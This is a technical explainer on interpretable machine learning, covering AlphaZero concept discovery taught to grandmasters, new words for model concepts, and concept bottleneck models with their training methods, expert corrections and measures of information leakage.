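Chess is a good place to look for alien concepts, because programs have outplayed people for decades. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tested whether top players could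 learn them.

The researchers began with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations from a position and settles on one. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in its activations, with few nonzero entries, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the chosen continuation and $z_t^{-}$ those along a worse one. A direction like this may represent something that the chosen continuation has more of. Reversing the inequality finds things that it avoids.

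The next two tests eliminated more than 98% of the candidates. To check that a concept was teachable, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To check that a concept was new, they tested whether they could reconstruct its direction better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

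The students were four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

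| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

This is encouraging, but it comes from four people, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues made that comparison with a network as the student, and found that examples of the concept helped more than random positions. They acknowledge that some of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from learning to look for stranger moves in general. We also can't conclude anything from this result about concepts that failed the teachability test.

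The concepts may not have been new, either. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen for it. The pawn move weakens the opposing king's defence, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Chess players have words for every part of this plan. The researchers say the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb, such as not giving up a queen for lesser pieces.

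If that is typical, a list of human concepts might be nearly complete for chess, as long as the later layers can combine them freely. A model like Steerling-8B, which only adds up the contributions of its concepts, would need a separate concept for each important combination. These combinations are hard to name, since the researchers could only roughly describe what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and they suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

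### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts. They accept that a long enough description in ordinary language might capture any machine concept, but argue that people can't easily reuse or combine ideas that take a paragraph to state. A new word also helps keep people from assuming that a machine concept matches one of their own, as they will if researchers find a neuron that roughly tracks sentiment and call it "sentiment".

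One method adds a word to the vocabulary of a finished language model and trains only the numbers that represent that word, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When nobody uses the word, the model behaves exactly as before. To learn a concept from a model, researchers had Google's Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word on the difference between the best and worst. Asking for responses that were extremely "good" in this new sense produced an average self-score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The difference is small, but the responses were informative. One "good" recipe was effusive, while the "not good" version was a refusal to give a recipe.

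Models can sometimes explain the new words, with odd results. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma a new word meaning "single-sentence" and asked it for synonyms. One was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened responses from Gemini, another Google model, even more. To both models "lack" apparently meant something like "brief", a meaning English speakers would be unlikely to guess.

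Longer explanations were more reliable. When the researchers replaced the new word with Gemma's own description of it, the description closed an average of 83% of the gap between ordinary responses and the target, compared with 92% for the word itself. But "lack" shows that a familiar label can affect a model in ways its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest, so someone has to run this kind of test.

### Restricting the model or extending the vocabulary

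For a task like grading knees, restricting the model to concepts radiologists already use is better than adding new ones. Radiologists already have words for these concepts, the list is short enough to read, and the developer can measure how much accuracy the model loses under the restriction. New concepts would give radiologists more to learn for little benefit.

The case for restricting a model to human concepts weakens as models become more capable than the people checking them. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a machine with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between its concepts and ours, since it can do things we don't yet know how to do. They are replying to people who expect scale to narrow that gap. If the gap does widen, a fixed list of human concepts will hold the model back, or the missing information will reach the output by some route nobody can read.

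Extending the vocabulary avoids this only if people learn the new concepts, which is slow. Four of the best chess players in the world partly learned 13 concepts, whereas Steerling-8B has about 100,000 unlabelled ones. A language model can name these quickly, but it would be naming variables that have already been learned, so the names are open to the same doubts as any other post-hoc interpretation.

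Developers will therefore have to choose which new concepts are worth teaching, probably starting with those that most affect high-stakes outputs. The chess study suggests a good test of the teaching, which is whether people can then predict the model's choices in cases they haven't seen. Until a concept passes such a test, it is safer to count its contribution as unexplained, even if it has a convincing name.

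## Training a concept bottleneck

Once a developer has a list of concepts, they train a network that first predicts those concepts from the input, then uses them to predict the answer. Researchers had built such systems for faces and animals by 2009, but networks that learned to predict answers directly from pixels soon overtook them. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 by showing how to add a concept bottleneck to almost any modern network, and most later designs modify their method.

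### Two maps and two losses

Every training example needs an input $x$, such as an X-ray, the correct answer $y$, and a label for each of the $k$ concepts, $c_1, \dots, c_k$. The model consists of two functions. The first, $g$, maps the input to predicted concepts, and the second, $f$, maps those predictions to an answer:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Koh and colleagues built this by resizing a late layer of an ordinary image network to have exactly $k$ units, one per concept. The network up to and including that layer is $g$, which does nearly all the computation. The rest is $f$, which can be as simple as a weighted sum. The loss $L_C$ measures how far each predicted concept is from its label, and $L_Y$ measures how far the answer is from the correct one. The trained model predicts the concepts itself, so it needs concept labels only during training.

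Independent training fits $g$ to predict the concept labels and $f$ to predict the output from those same labels, and the developer connects the two afterwards. The inputs $f$ receives in use may therefore differ from those it was trained on. If radiologists score bone spurs in whole numbers, $f$ is trained only on whole numbers, but in use it receives predictions from $g$ such as 1.4, some of which are wrong.

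Sequential training fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on $g$'s predictions, so $f$ can compensate for $g$'s systematic errors. If $g$ regularly scores bone spurs too low, $f$ learns to give those scores extra weight. This helps when $f$ uses $g$'s scores, but when a radiologist enters the true value instead, $f$ gives it too much weight.

Joint training adjusts both functions at once to minimise

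$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. With $\lambda$ near zero this is an ordinary network, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches sequential training. Joint training lets errors in the answer reshape the concept predictions, which can make the answers more accurate but can also pull the concept scores away from their labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured this in a bird model that computes each concept from a small patch of the image. Joint training raised the accuracy with which a linear classifier could name the species from the concept scores from 43% to 55%, but it cut the accuracy of the concepts themselves from 90% to 71%.

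### The experiments of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested all three ways of training on images of knees and birds. The knee data had 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, with no patient in both the training and test sets. The ten knee concepts cover only three findings (bone spurs, joint space narrowing and hardened bone) at different places in the joint. The researchers dropped eight other concepts, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the training images lacked them.

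In the knee data, radiologists had recorded most of the findings used as concept labels only for people with osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers assumed that everyone else did not have them. A patient's concept labels therefore depend partly on the grade that the model is supposed to predict from them.

The bird dataset, CUB, had 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowd workers had marked 312 attributes and often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled this by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows were marked as having black wings, they labeled every crow that way. They kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had.

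| Training | Knee grade error (root mean square) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee X-ray task, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird identification task, joint training closed most of the accuracy gap between the bottleneck model and the ordinary network.

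The bottleneck also helped when backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds during training and was harder to confuse with any of them. The researchers designed this test so that models relying on backgrounds would do badly, and they don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help in the same way.

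When the researchers simulated corrections, supplying the true values of two concepts cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten supplied, the independent model did best because its $f$ had learned from true values. But a joint knee model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. On birds, corrections helped the independent and sequential models but not the standard joint model, which had been the most accurate of the three. A developer who picks the most accurate model may therefore get one that doesn't improve when experts correct its concepts.

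The bird results also overstate how much corrections help. Because of the majority vote, each species has a unique list of 112 labels. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the true lists, and it identified every bird. So giving a model the "true" concepts comes close to giving it the species. Koh and colleagues reduced the problem by marking attributes as absent if they weren't visible in the photograph, but still called their results optimistic. Saralajew and colleagues used the crowd workers' original marks for each image, which agreed with the species-level labels only about 82% of the time. Using only those marks, their best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time.

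### One correction with numbers

Consider a simplified knee grader with three concepts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (severe), and a linear $f$ that gives a grade from 0 to 3:

$$\hat y = 1.0 \times \text{spurs} + 1.4 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.6 \times \text{hardening}$$

For one X-ray, $g$ predicts 0.9 for spurs, 0.8 for narrowing and 0.3 for hardening, so the grade is

$$1.0(0.9) + 1.4(0.8) + 0.6(0.3) = 0.90 + 1.12 + 0.18 = 2.20$$

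The radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is a smudge on the image and sets that score to 0. The model doesn't look at the X-ray again. It only recomputes the last step:

$$1.0(0) + 1.4(0.8) + 0.6(0.3) = 1.30$$

The nearest whole grade drops from 2 to 1. With a linear $f$, she could have predicted the change in the unrounded grade by multiplying the weight by the correction, $1.0 \times (-0.9)$. With the three-layer $f$ of the real knee grader, she would have to run the model to find out. But when Koh and colleagues gave the knee grader a linear $f$, corrections reduced its error by less than they did with the three-layer one, and they couldn't explain why.

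The correction changes how the model represents the knee, and the corrected concept needn't cause the disease. If swelling were a concept and only accompanied arthritis, correcting the swelling score could still make the model's grade more accurate, even though reducing the real swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis.

### Setting a concept to exactly 0 or 1

Yes-or-no concepts such as "red wing" raise a practical difficulty. For these, $g$ produces a number $\ell$ called a logit, which can be anything from minus to plus infinity, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

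$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ takes logits as input. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of about 2.2, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.999 to 6.9, but a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, and 0 to minus infinity. So if a birdwatcher says the wing is definitely red, there is no finite logit to enter.

Koh and colleagues worked around this by using percentiles of the logits that the model gave a concept across the training data. They entered the 95th percentile to mark the concept as present and the 5th to mark it as absent. This keeps the value within the range $f$ received in training, but the choice of percentiles is arbitrary and can fail for rare concepts. If 5% of the training images have red wings and the model ranks them all above the rest, the 95th percentile is roughly the lowest logit of any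 red-winged bird, so marking the wings as definitely red enters only a borderline value.

Almudévar and colleagues object that the workaround ignores probability theory. By Bayes' rule, the right logits for a red-winged bird depend on how logits are distributed over all images, which an ordinary bottleneck doesn't model. Their design trains each yes-or-no variable to stay near $+3$ when the concept is present and near $-3$ when it is absent, so anyone correcting a concept has a definite value to set.

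A simpler remedy is to give $f$ probabilities instead of logits, so a person can enter 0 or 1 directly. When Koh and colleagues did this with the joint bird model, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that the sigmoid, which flattens large logits, made training harder. Independent training avoids the problem because $f$ learns from zeros and ones.

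### Hard concepts

A concept's predicted probability can carry information beyond what its label describes. If the model gives "red wing" 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another, $f$ can learn to tell the two apart by the second decimal place, which is a form of leakage. Hard concepts prevent this form of leakage by rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 before it is passed to $f$, and they also make corrections trivial.

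Rounding concept predictions to zero or one usually lowers accuracy, especially if the list of concepts is incomplete. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Havasi and colleagues proposed two additions in 2022 for this reason. One was a separate path, also limited to zeros and ones, for information the concepts leave out. The other let the concepts depend on each other.

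### Concepts that depend on each other

In the worked example, removing the bone spur left joint space narrowing at 0.8. A radiologist might reconsider the narrowing too, because arthritis tends to cause both. An autoregressive bottleneck, which Havasi and colleagues introduced, captures such links by predicting the concepts in order, each in the light of the earlier ones:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_j p(c_j \mid c_1, \dots, c_{j-1}, x)$$

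When a model predicts concepts one at a time, correcting one concept can change its predictions for others, so a person may have fewer corrections to make. But predicting concepts this way is slow. A stochastic bottleneck, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed in 2024, predicts all the concept logits together, along with how strongly they vary with one another.

Both methods learn the links from data, whereas Kalampalikis and colleagues let the developer specify them as a graph of which concepts may influence which other concepts and answers. In a model that recognises clothing, for example, "clothes" may influence "tops", and "tops" may influence "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt", but "shoes" cannot influence "T-shirt". The network enforces this by fixing the forbidden connections at zero. For bird recognition, training took about 2.5 times as long as for a plain bottleneck, compared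 with 9 times for the stochastic version and 14 for the autoregressive one.

### Concept embeddings

A single number per concept may be too narrow for a hard task. A concept embedding model gives each concept two vectors, which $g$ computes from the image, one for the concept being present and one for its absence. It blends them according to the predicted probability:

$$e_j = p_j\, e_j^{+} + (1 - p_j)\, e_j^{-}$$

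The function $f$ reads $e_j$ instead of a single score. A correction sets $p_j$ to 0 or 1, so $f$ receives one of the two vectors rather than an infinite logit. During training, the developer randomly replaces some predicted probabilities with true labels so that $f$ learns to respond to corrections.

The drawback of an embedding model is that its vectors can hold anything about the image. In tests by Saralajew and colleagues, one such model identified 76.9% of birds, while a classifier given only that model's concept scores, the part a person would read, identified 69.7%.

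Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth accepting. When a bird model had only 22 labelled concepts, independent training reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3%, with almost equal concept accuracy. Correcting the concepts in such hybrids tends to have little effect on their answers, but it worked well in this one because training also penalized errors in the answer when every concept was set to its true value. Training with corrected concepts therefore seems to matter a good deal, whatever the architecture.

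### Concepts that another model labels

Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, and many recent bottlenecks avoid it. A language model is given only the class names and lists concepts that might help tell the classes apart. A vision-language model, which has been trained to match images with text, then scores how well each concept fits each image, and these scores replace the human labels.

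Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a basic flaw in several well-known models of this kind. Their last steps are both linear. If $h$ is the image network's output, $W_c$ maps it to concepts and $W_f$ maps the concepts to an answer, then

$$\hat y = W_f W_c h = W h$$

With enough concepts, the product $W$ can be whatever an ordinary linear classifier would have learned, so the choice of concepts hardly affects accuracy. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", or with vocabulary from Roman law, still left accuracy above 85% on 100 categories of everyday photographs.

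They fixed this by adding a nonlinear step to the part that predicts the concepts. With random strings, accuracy then fell by about 25 percentage points, so the choice of concepts did matter. But the model still did far better than the 1% expected by chance, so even meaningless concept scores evidently carry a lot of information about the picture.

In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a bottleneck without a list of concepts. They start with an ordinary classifier, which acts as a teacher, and thousands of unnamed units from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, they find the images where the bottleneck differs most from the teacher, look at the parts of those images that only the teacher uses, and add the unit that best explains the difference. They report accuracy close to or better than the teacher's, with about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that need no labels.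 The chosen units are named only at the end, and a person can realistically check a few dozen names.

### How large the accuracy gap is now

Identifying bird species is still the standard test. The table gives the percentage that each model identified correctly. The image networks differ between studies, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

| Study | Unconstrained | Plain bottleneck | Autoregressive | Stochastic |
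|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, 2020 | 82.5 | 80.1 | – | – |
| Almudévar and colleagues, 2025 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2025 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.6 |

In the two recent comparisons, a plain bottleneck scored within about a point of the unconstrained network, while the versions with hard concepts lost two to eight points. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 69.9% for sequential training, 70.4% for independent training and 73.2% for its own design, which ranks the concepts so that a user can work with only the first few. In one test, this design reached 72.1% with its first 16 concepts.

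Results on other images vary more. Tapli and colleagues compared their bottleneck with an unconstrained linear classifier on the same image network. With a strong recent network, the bottleneck scored 96.1% on the 100 categories and the unconstrained classifier 96.6%. With an older network, the gap was between one and six points, depending on which vision-language model supplied the concept scores. On photographs of 365 kinds of place, the bottleneck scored 35.4% and the unconstrained classifier 47.3%, even though the bottleneck was trained partly to imitate that classifier. Perhaps the language model's concepts don't capture what distinguishes one kind of place from another.

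A small accuracy gap between a concept bottleneck and an unconstrained network can mean that the bottleneck is using more than its labeled concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues also tested clothing images with eight deliberately coarse concepts, which can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. A classifier given the true concepts got 60% right, which is about the best that any model using only those concepts should manage. The autoregressive and stochastic bottlenecks scored 52% and 58%. The plain bottleneck scored 91%, close to the unconstrained network's 93%, so its concept scores must have carried information beyond the eight concepts.

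## Testing whether concepts carry hidden information

The clothing classifier scored 91%, although its concepts as labeled could support only 60%. This is a case of leakage, in which concept variables hold information that their labels don't describe. Leakage is the best-documented way that legibility training can produce a model that looks readable but whose concepts don't faithfully explain its answers. It can happen even when the concepts are useless for the task.

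### A digit model that should have failed

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. It had only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so the correct concept labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. With equal numbers of odd and even digits left, the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

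The researchers used sequential training, so the part of the model that predicts concepts never received the odd-or-even labels and was not rewarded for passing on the answer. Its scores could still carry information about other digits, because a score between 0 and 1 depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. The scores for "is a 4" correlated strongly (−0.72) with the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

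Suppose the model scores an image of a 0 at 0.02 for "is a 4", and an image of a 9, which looks a little more like a 4, at 0.08. Neither is a 4, so anyone reading the scores will correctly conclude that the model found no 4, and the concept accuracy is 100%. But the last step of the model might take the score $p$ and compute

$$s = 100\,(p - 0.05)$$

then use the sigmoid function to turn $s$ into a probability that the digit is odd. The 0 gets $s = -3$, a 5% chance of being odd, and the 9 gets $s = 3$, a 95% chance. Both answers are right, for a reason that has nothing to do with 4s.

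The concept loss does little to prevent this. The usual loss for an absent concept is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is about 0.02 for the first image and 0.08 for the second. Joint training would keep the difference, because removing it would lower the concept loss by only 0.06 on one image, while keeping it lowers the loss on the answer from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to 0.05.

Now suppose a person corrects both scores to their true value, 0. Both images get $s = -5$, so the model classifies both as even, and its answer for the 9 changes from right to wrong. If the person instead enters 1 to indicate that an image is a 4, $s$ becomes 95 and the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to the 4 being odd.

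### What rounding fixes

Rounding both scores to 0 removes the difference between them. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the digit experiment without 3s and 4s. Rounding cut the accuracy from 67% to about 50%, as expected.

But rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In one artificial dataset, the useful information was that a concept was ambiguous, and a model with rounded concepts got only 52% right. The remedy was to run the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, round each result, and average the votes. This raised accuracy on that dataset to 95% and left the digit model's accuracy at 50%. The rounding has to come before the averaging, because averaging unrounded scores let the digit model's accuracy rise back to 65%.

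Concepts can support accurate predictions without being meaningful, even when their scores are rounded to yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and treated the side an image fell on as a concept. The true yes-or-no values of 100 such concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and a network's unrounded scores reached 92%. The 78% result shows that a long list of arbitrary yes-or-no facts can describe an image fairly well, though it isn't strictly leakage, since the information is in the labels themselves.

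### Sufficient but not minimal

Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to concept bottlenecks being trained to make each variable $z_j$ sufficient for its concept $c_j$ but not minimal. A sufficient variable keeps all the information about the concept, and a minimal one keeps nothing else. A variable could therefore even encode the entire input and still meet the training requirement, as long as the concept could be recovered from it.

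Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ordinary concept training increases $I(Z_j;C_j)$. The quantity it ignores is

$$I(Z_j;\, X \mid C_j)$$

which is the information the variable holds about the input $X$ once the concept's true value is known. For a minimal variable this is zero. In the digit example it is above zero, because the score still separates a 0 from a 9 after someone has established that neither is a 4.

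Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty on this quantity. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so the researchers use an approximation that comes down to a squared distance,

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t(c_j)\big)^2$$

where $t(c_j)$ is the fixed target for each value of the concept ($+3$ for present and $-3$ for absent) and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model also adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to each variable. As logits, the scores 0.02 and 0.08 are −3.9 and −2.4. The penalty pulls both towards −3, and the noise blurs whatever gap is left.

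The researchers measured leakage by leaving some known factors off the concept list, then checking how much of the remaining uncertainty about those factors the model's variables removed. The table shows results for bird photographs and for MPI3D, an image dataset where the task was to name an object's shape from concepts describing other properties of the scene.

| Model | MPI3D: leaked information | MPI3D: correct answers | Birds: leaked information | Birds: correct answers |
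|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the concepts evidently contain very little information about shape, and nearly all of the plain bottleneck's 99.9% accuracy came from leakage. A developer who saw only that figure would have thought the concept list was excellent. On birds, the strong penalty lowered task accuracy by about four points, while concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

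The penalty works less well on varied photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects and animals, even the strong version only reduced the leaked information from 18.5% to 17.6%. The measure can also miss leaks. On another set of artificial images, a model with a weak penalty leaked only 2.5% by this measure but still named every shape correctly. The measure covered only floor and wall colours, and the model was probably leaking the shape itself.

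The researchers also simulated corrections on three sets of photographs. Plain bottlenecks sometimes made more errors as they received more of the true concept values. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally improved most, especially when the researchers corrected only some concepts. On a set of animal photographs where every model leaked little, the method made almost no difference.

### Two scores for leakage

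Almudévar and colleagues could measure leakage this way because they had hidden the missing factors themselves, but developers usually don't know which factors are missing. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines two scores that developers can compute from only the predicted concepts $\hat c$, the true concepts $c$ and the correct answers $y$.

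The concepts-task leakage score asks whether a predicted concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the leakage score runs from 0 to 1. In the digit example, the true concept is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. If the model predicted 0.02 for every even digit and 0.08 for every odd one, the predicted concept would fully reveal the answer, and the leakage score would be 1. When the predicted concept reveals less than the true one, the formula returns 0, because the model has learned the concept badly rather than leaked information through it.

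The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. To put every pair on a common scale, it divides the information that two quantities share by the geometric mean of their uncertainties:

$$N(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The score is the amount by which this is higher for the predicted concepts than for the true ones, or zero if it isn't higher:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

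Bone spurs and joint space narrowing often occur together, so their scores should share some information. Only the excess counts as leakage.

To run the test, a developer takes examples that the model didn't train on, records its predicted concepts, and estimates these quantities with a standard method based on each example's nearest neighbours. The developer then averages over concepts and repeats this for several training runs to see how much the scores vary. A model with independently trained, rounded concepts is a useful check, because it should score about zero on both. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the estimate.

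The scores are most useful for comparing models. Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other lower, the test is inconclusive. The scores for individual concepts also show which concepts are riskiest to correct.

Measuring accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. The researchers compared two models that predicted every concept and every answer correctly on a set of artificial images. When they gave both models the true concepts, one still got every answer right, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest for photographs of skin lesions,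 the only medical data in the study, so a hospital shouldn't rely on the score alone.

A score near zero is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.0017 and 0.0000 for one design, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a plain bottleneck. That design scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from the concepts. Anyone running the test should also alter some concepts and check that the answer changes.

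Another weakness is that the scores consider concepts only singly or in pairs. Three variables could each say nothing about the answer but reveal it together. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes a measure that would catch this:

$$I(y;\, \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

A developer trains one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. The difference between their losses on new data estimates the leakage, because the predicted concepts shouldn't help a classifier that already has the true ones. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable estimates, and the classifiers' probabilities have to be well calibrated. With little data, noise sometimes made the estimate negative, although leakage can't be negative in theory. The evidence for this measure comes almost entirely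 from artificial data.

### When a correction makes the answer worse

An easier test is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones and see whether accuracy falls. To run it properly, a developer corrects every concept and compares the model's accuracy with that of a new final step trained on the true concepts, which shows how accurate predictions from those concepts can be. If the model does much worse, its own final step probably depends on information that the true concepts don't contain.

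Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance after corrections as certain evidence of leakage, and good performance as weak evidence against it. The claim of certainty seems too strong. If a sequentially trained final step has learned to compensate for systematic errors in the scores, it will overcorrect when given true values, even if the scores carry no hidden information.

The test fails for concept embedding models, which use a pair of vectors for each concept. On MPI3D these models leaked even more than an ordinary network (43.2% against 35.0%), yet such models often improve when someone corrects their concepts. This may be partly because random corrections during training always select the vector that matches the true label, so that vector can end up with more information about the answer than the other one. Parisini and colleagues found this on birds and on one artificial dataset,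 but not on three others. Where this happens, a correction improves the answer partly by selecting the more informative vector, so the improvement is little evidence that the model uses the concept as a person would.

### What causes leakage

Missing concepts are the most obvious cause of hidden information. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are true. Predictions based on only two of the concepts can be right at most 75% of the time, because the third decides the answer when those two disagree. But a jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts got more than 90% right, and each of its variables partly predicted the third concept. Adding an unlabelled variable didn't solve the problem, because it didn't reliably capture the missing concept.

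Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. They also identify three causes that a developer can control, including giving too little weight to the concept loss and using variables that can hold more than their labels need, such as unbounded logits or whole vectors for yes-or-no concepts. Increasing the concept loss weight, $\lambda$, only helps up to a point. Leakage levelled off above zero, and at very high values of $\lambda$ training sometimes failed or leakage rose again.

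The remaining cause is a final step that is too simple, which increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. Developers often choose a weighted sum for this step because people can read it. But if narrowing counts for more when bone spurs are also present, a weighted sum of the two scores can't express that. Joint training may then raise the narrowing score itself in knees with spurs, which makes the concepts harder to read.

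A developer can check for some causes of hidden information before building the model by training several classifiers on the true concept labels. If a flexible classifier does well and a weighted sum doesn't, the model's final step needs to be more flexible. If none of the classifiers does well, concepts are probably missing. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no more labelled concepts are available, the task isn't suited to a concept-based approach with that data.

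### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks this standard would rule out most real uses, because concept lists are almost always incomplete. In the bird experiment with 22 concepts, the hybrid model was about 26 points more accurate than the model without leakage, and few people would give up that much accuracy to avoid leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra information covers everything relevant to the answer that the concepts leave out. Localisation means that all the information the model uses about a concept is in the part that a person edits. Training encourages both by penalising errors in the answer when every concept is set to its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that this penalty maximises sufficiency under idealised assumptions, including localisation. There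 is no such proof for localisation, which relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

There is some evidence for that tendency. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, chose 22 of its neurons, and added the same penalty, with the true concept values in place of those neurons' activations. Nothing in the training required the neurons to predict the concepts, but they came to do so moderately well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

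The paper also compares which inputs matter most to the final step. For each species, the five largest weights in the leaky model trained with the penalty and the five largest in the leak-free model had 4.3 inputs in common on average. Two copies of the leak-free model, trained from different random starts, shared 4.5, while the leaky model trained without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the leak-free model. So the penalty seems to make the model use the labelled concepts in much the same way as a leak-free model. But a list of the largest weights doesn't show how much of each answer comes from them, and hundreds of small weights can add up. The extra 26 points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 labels.

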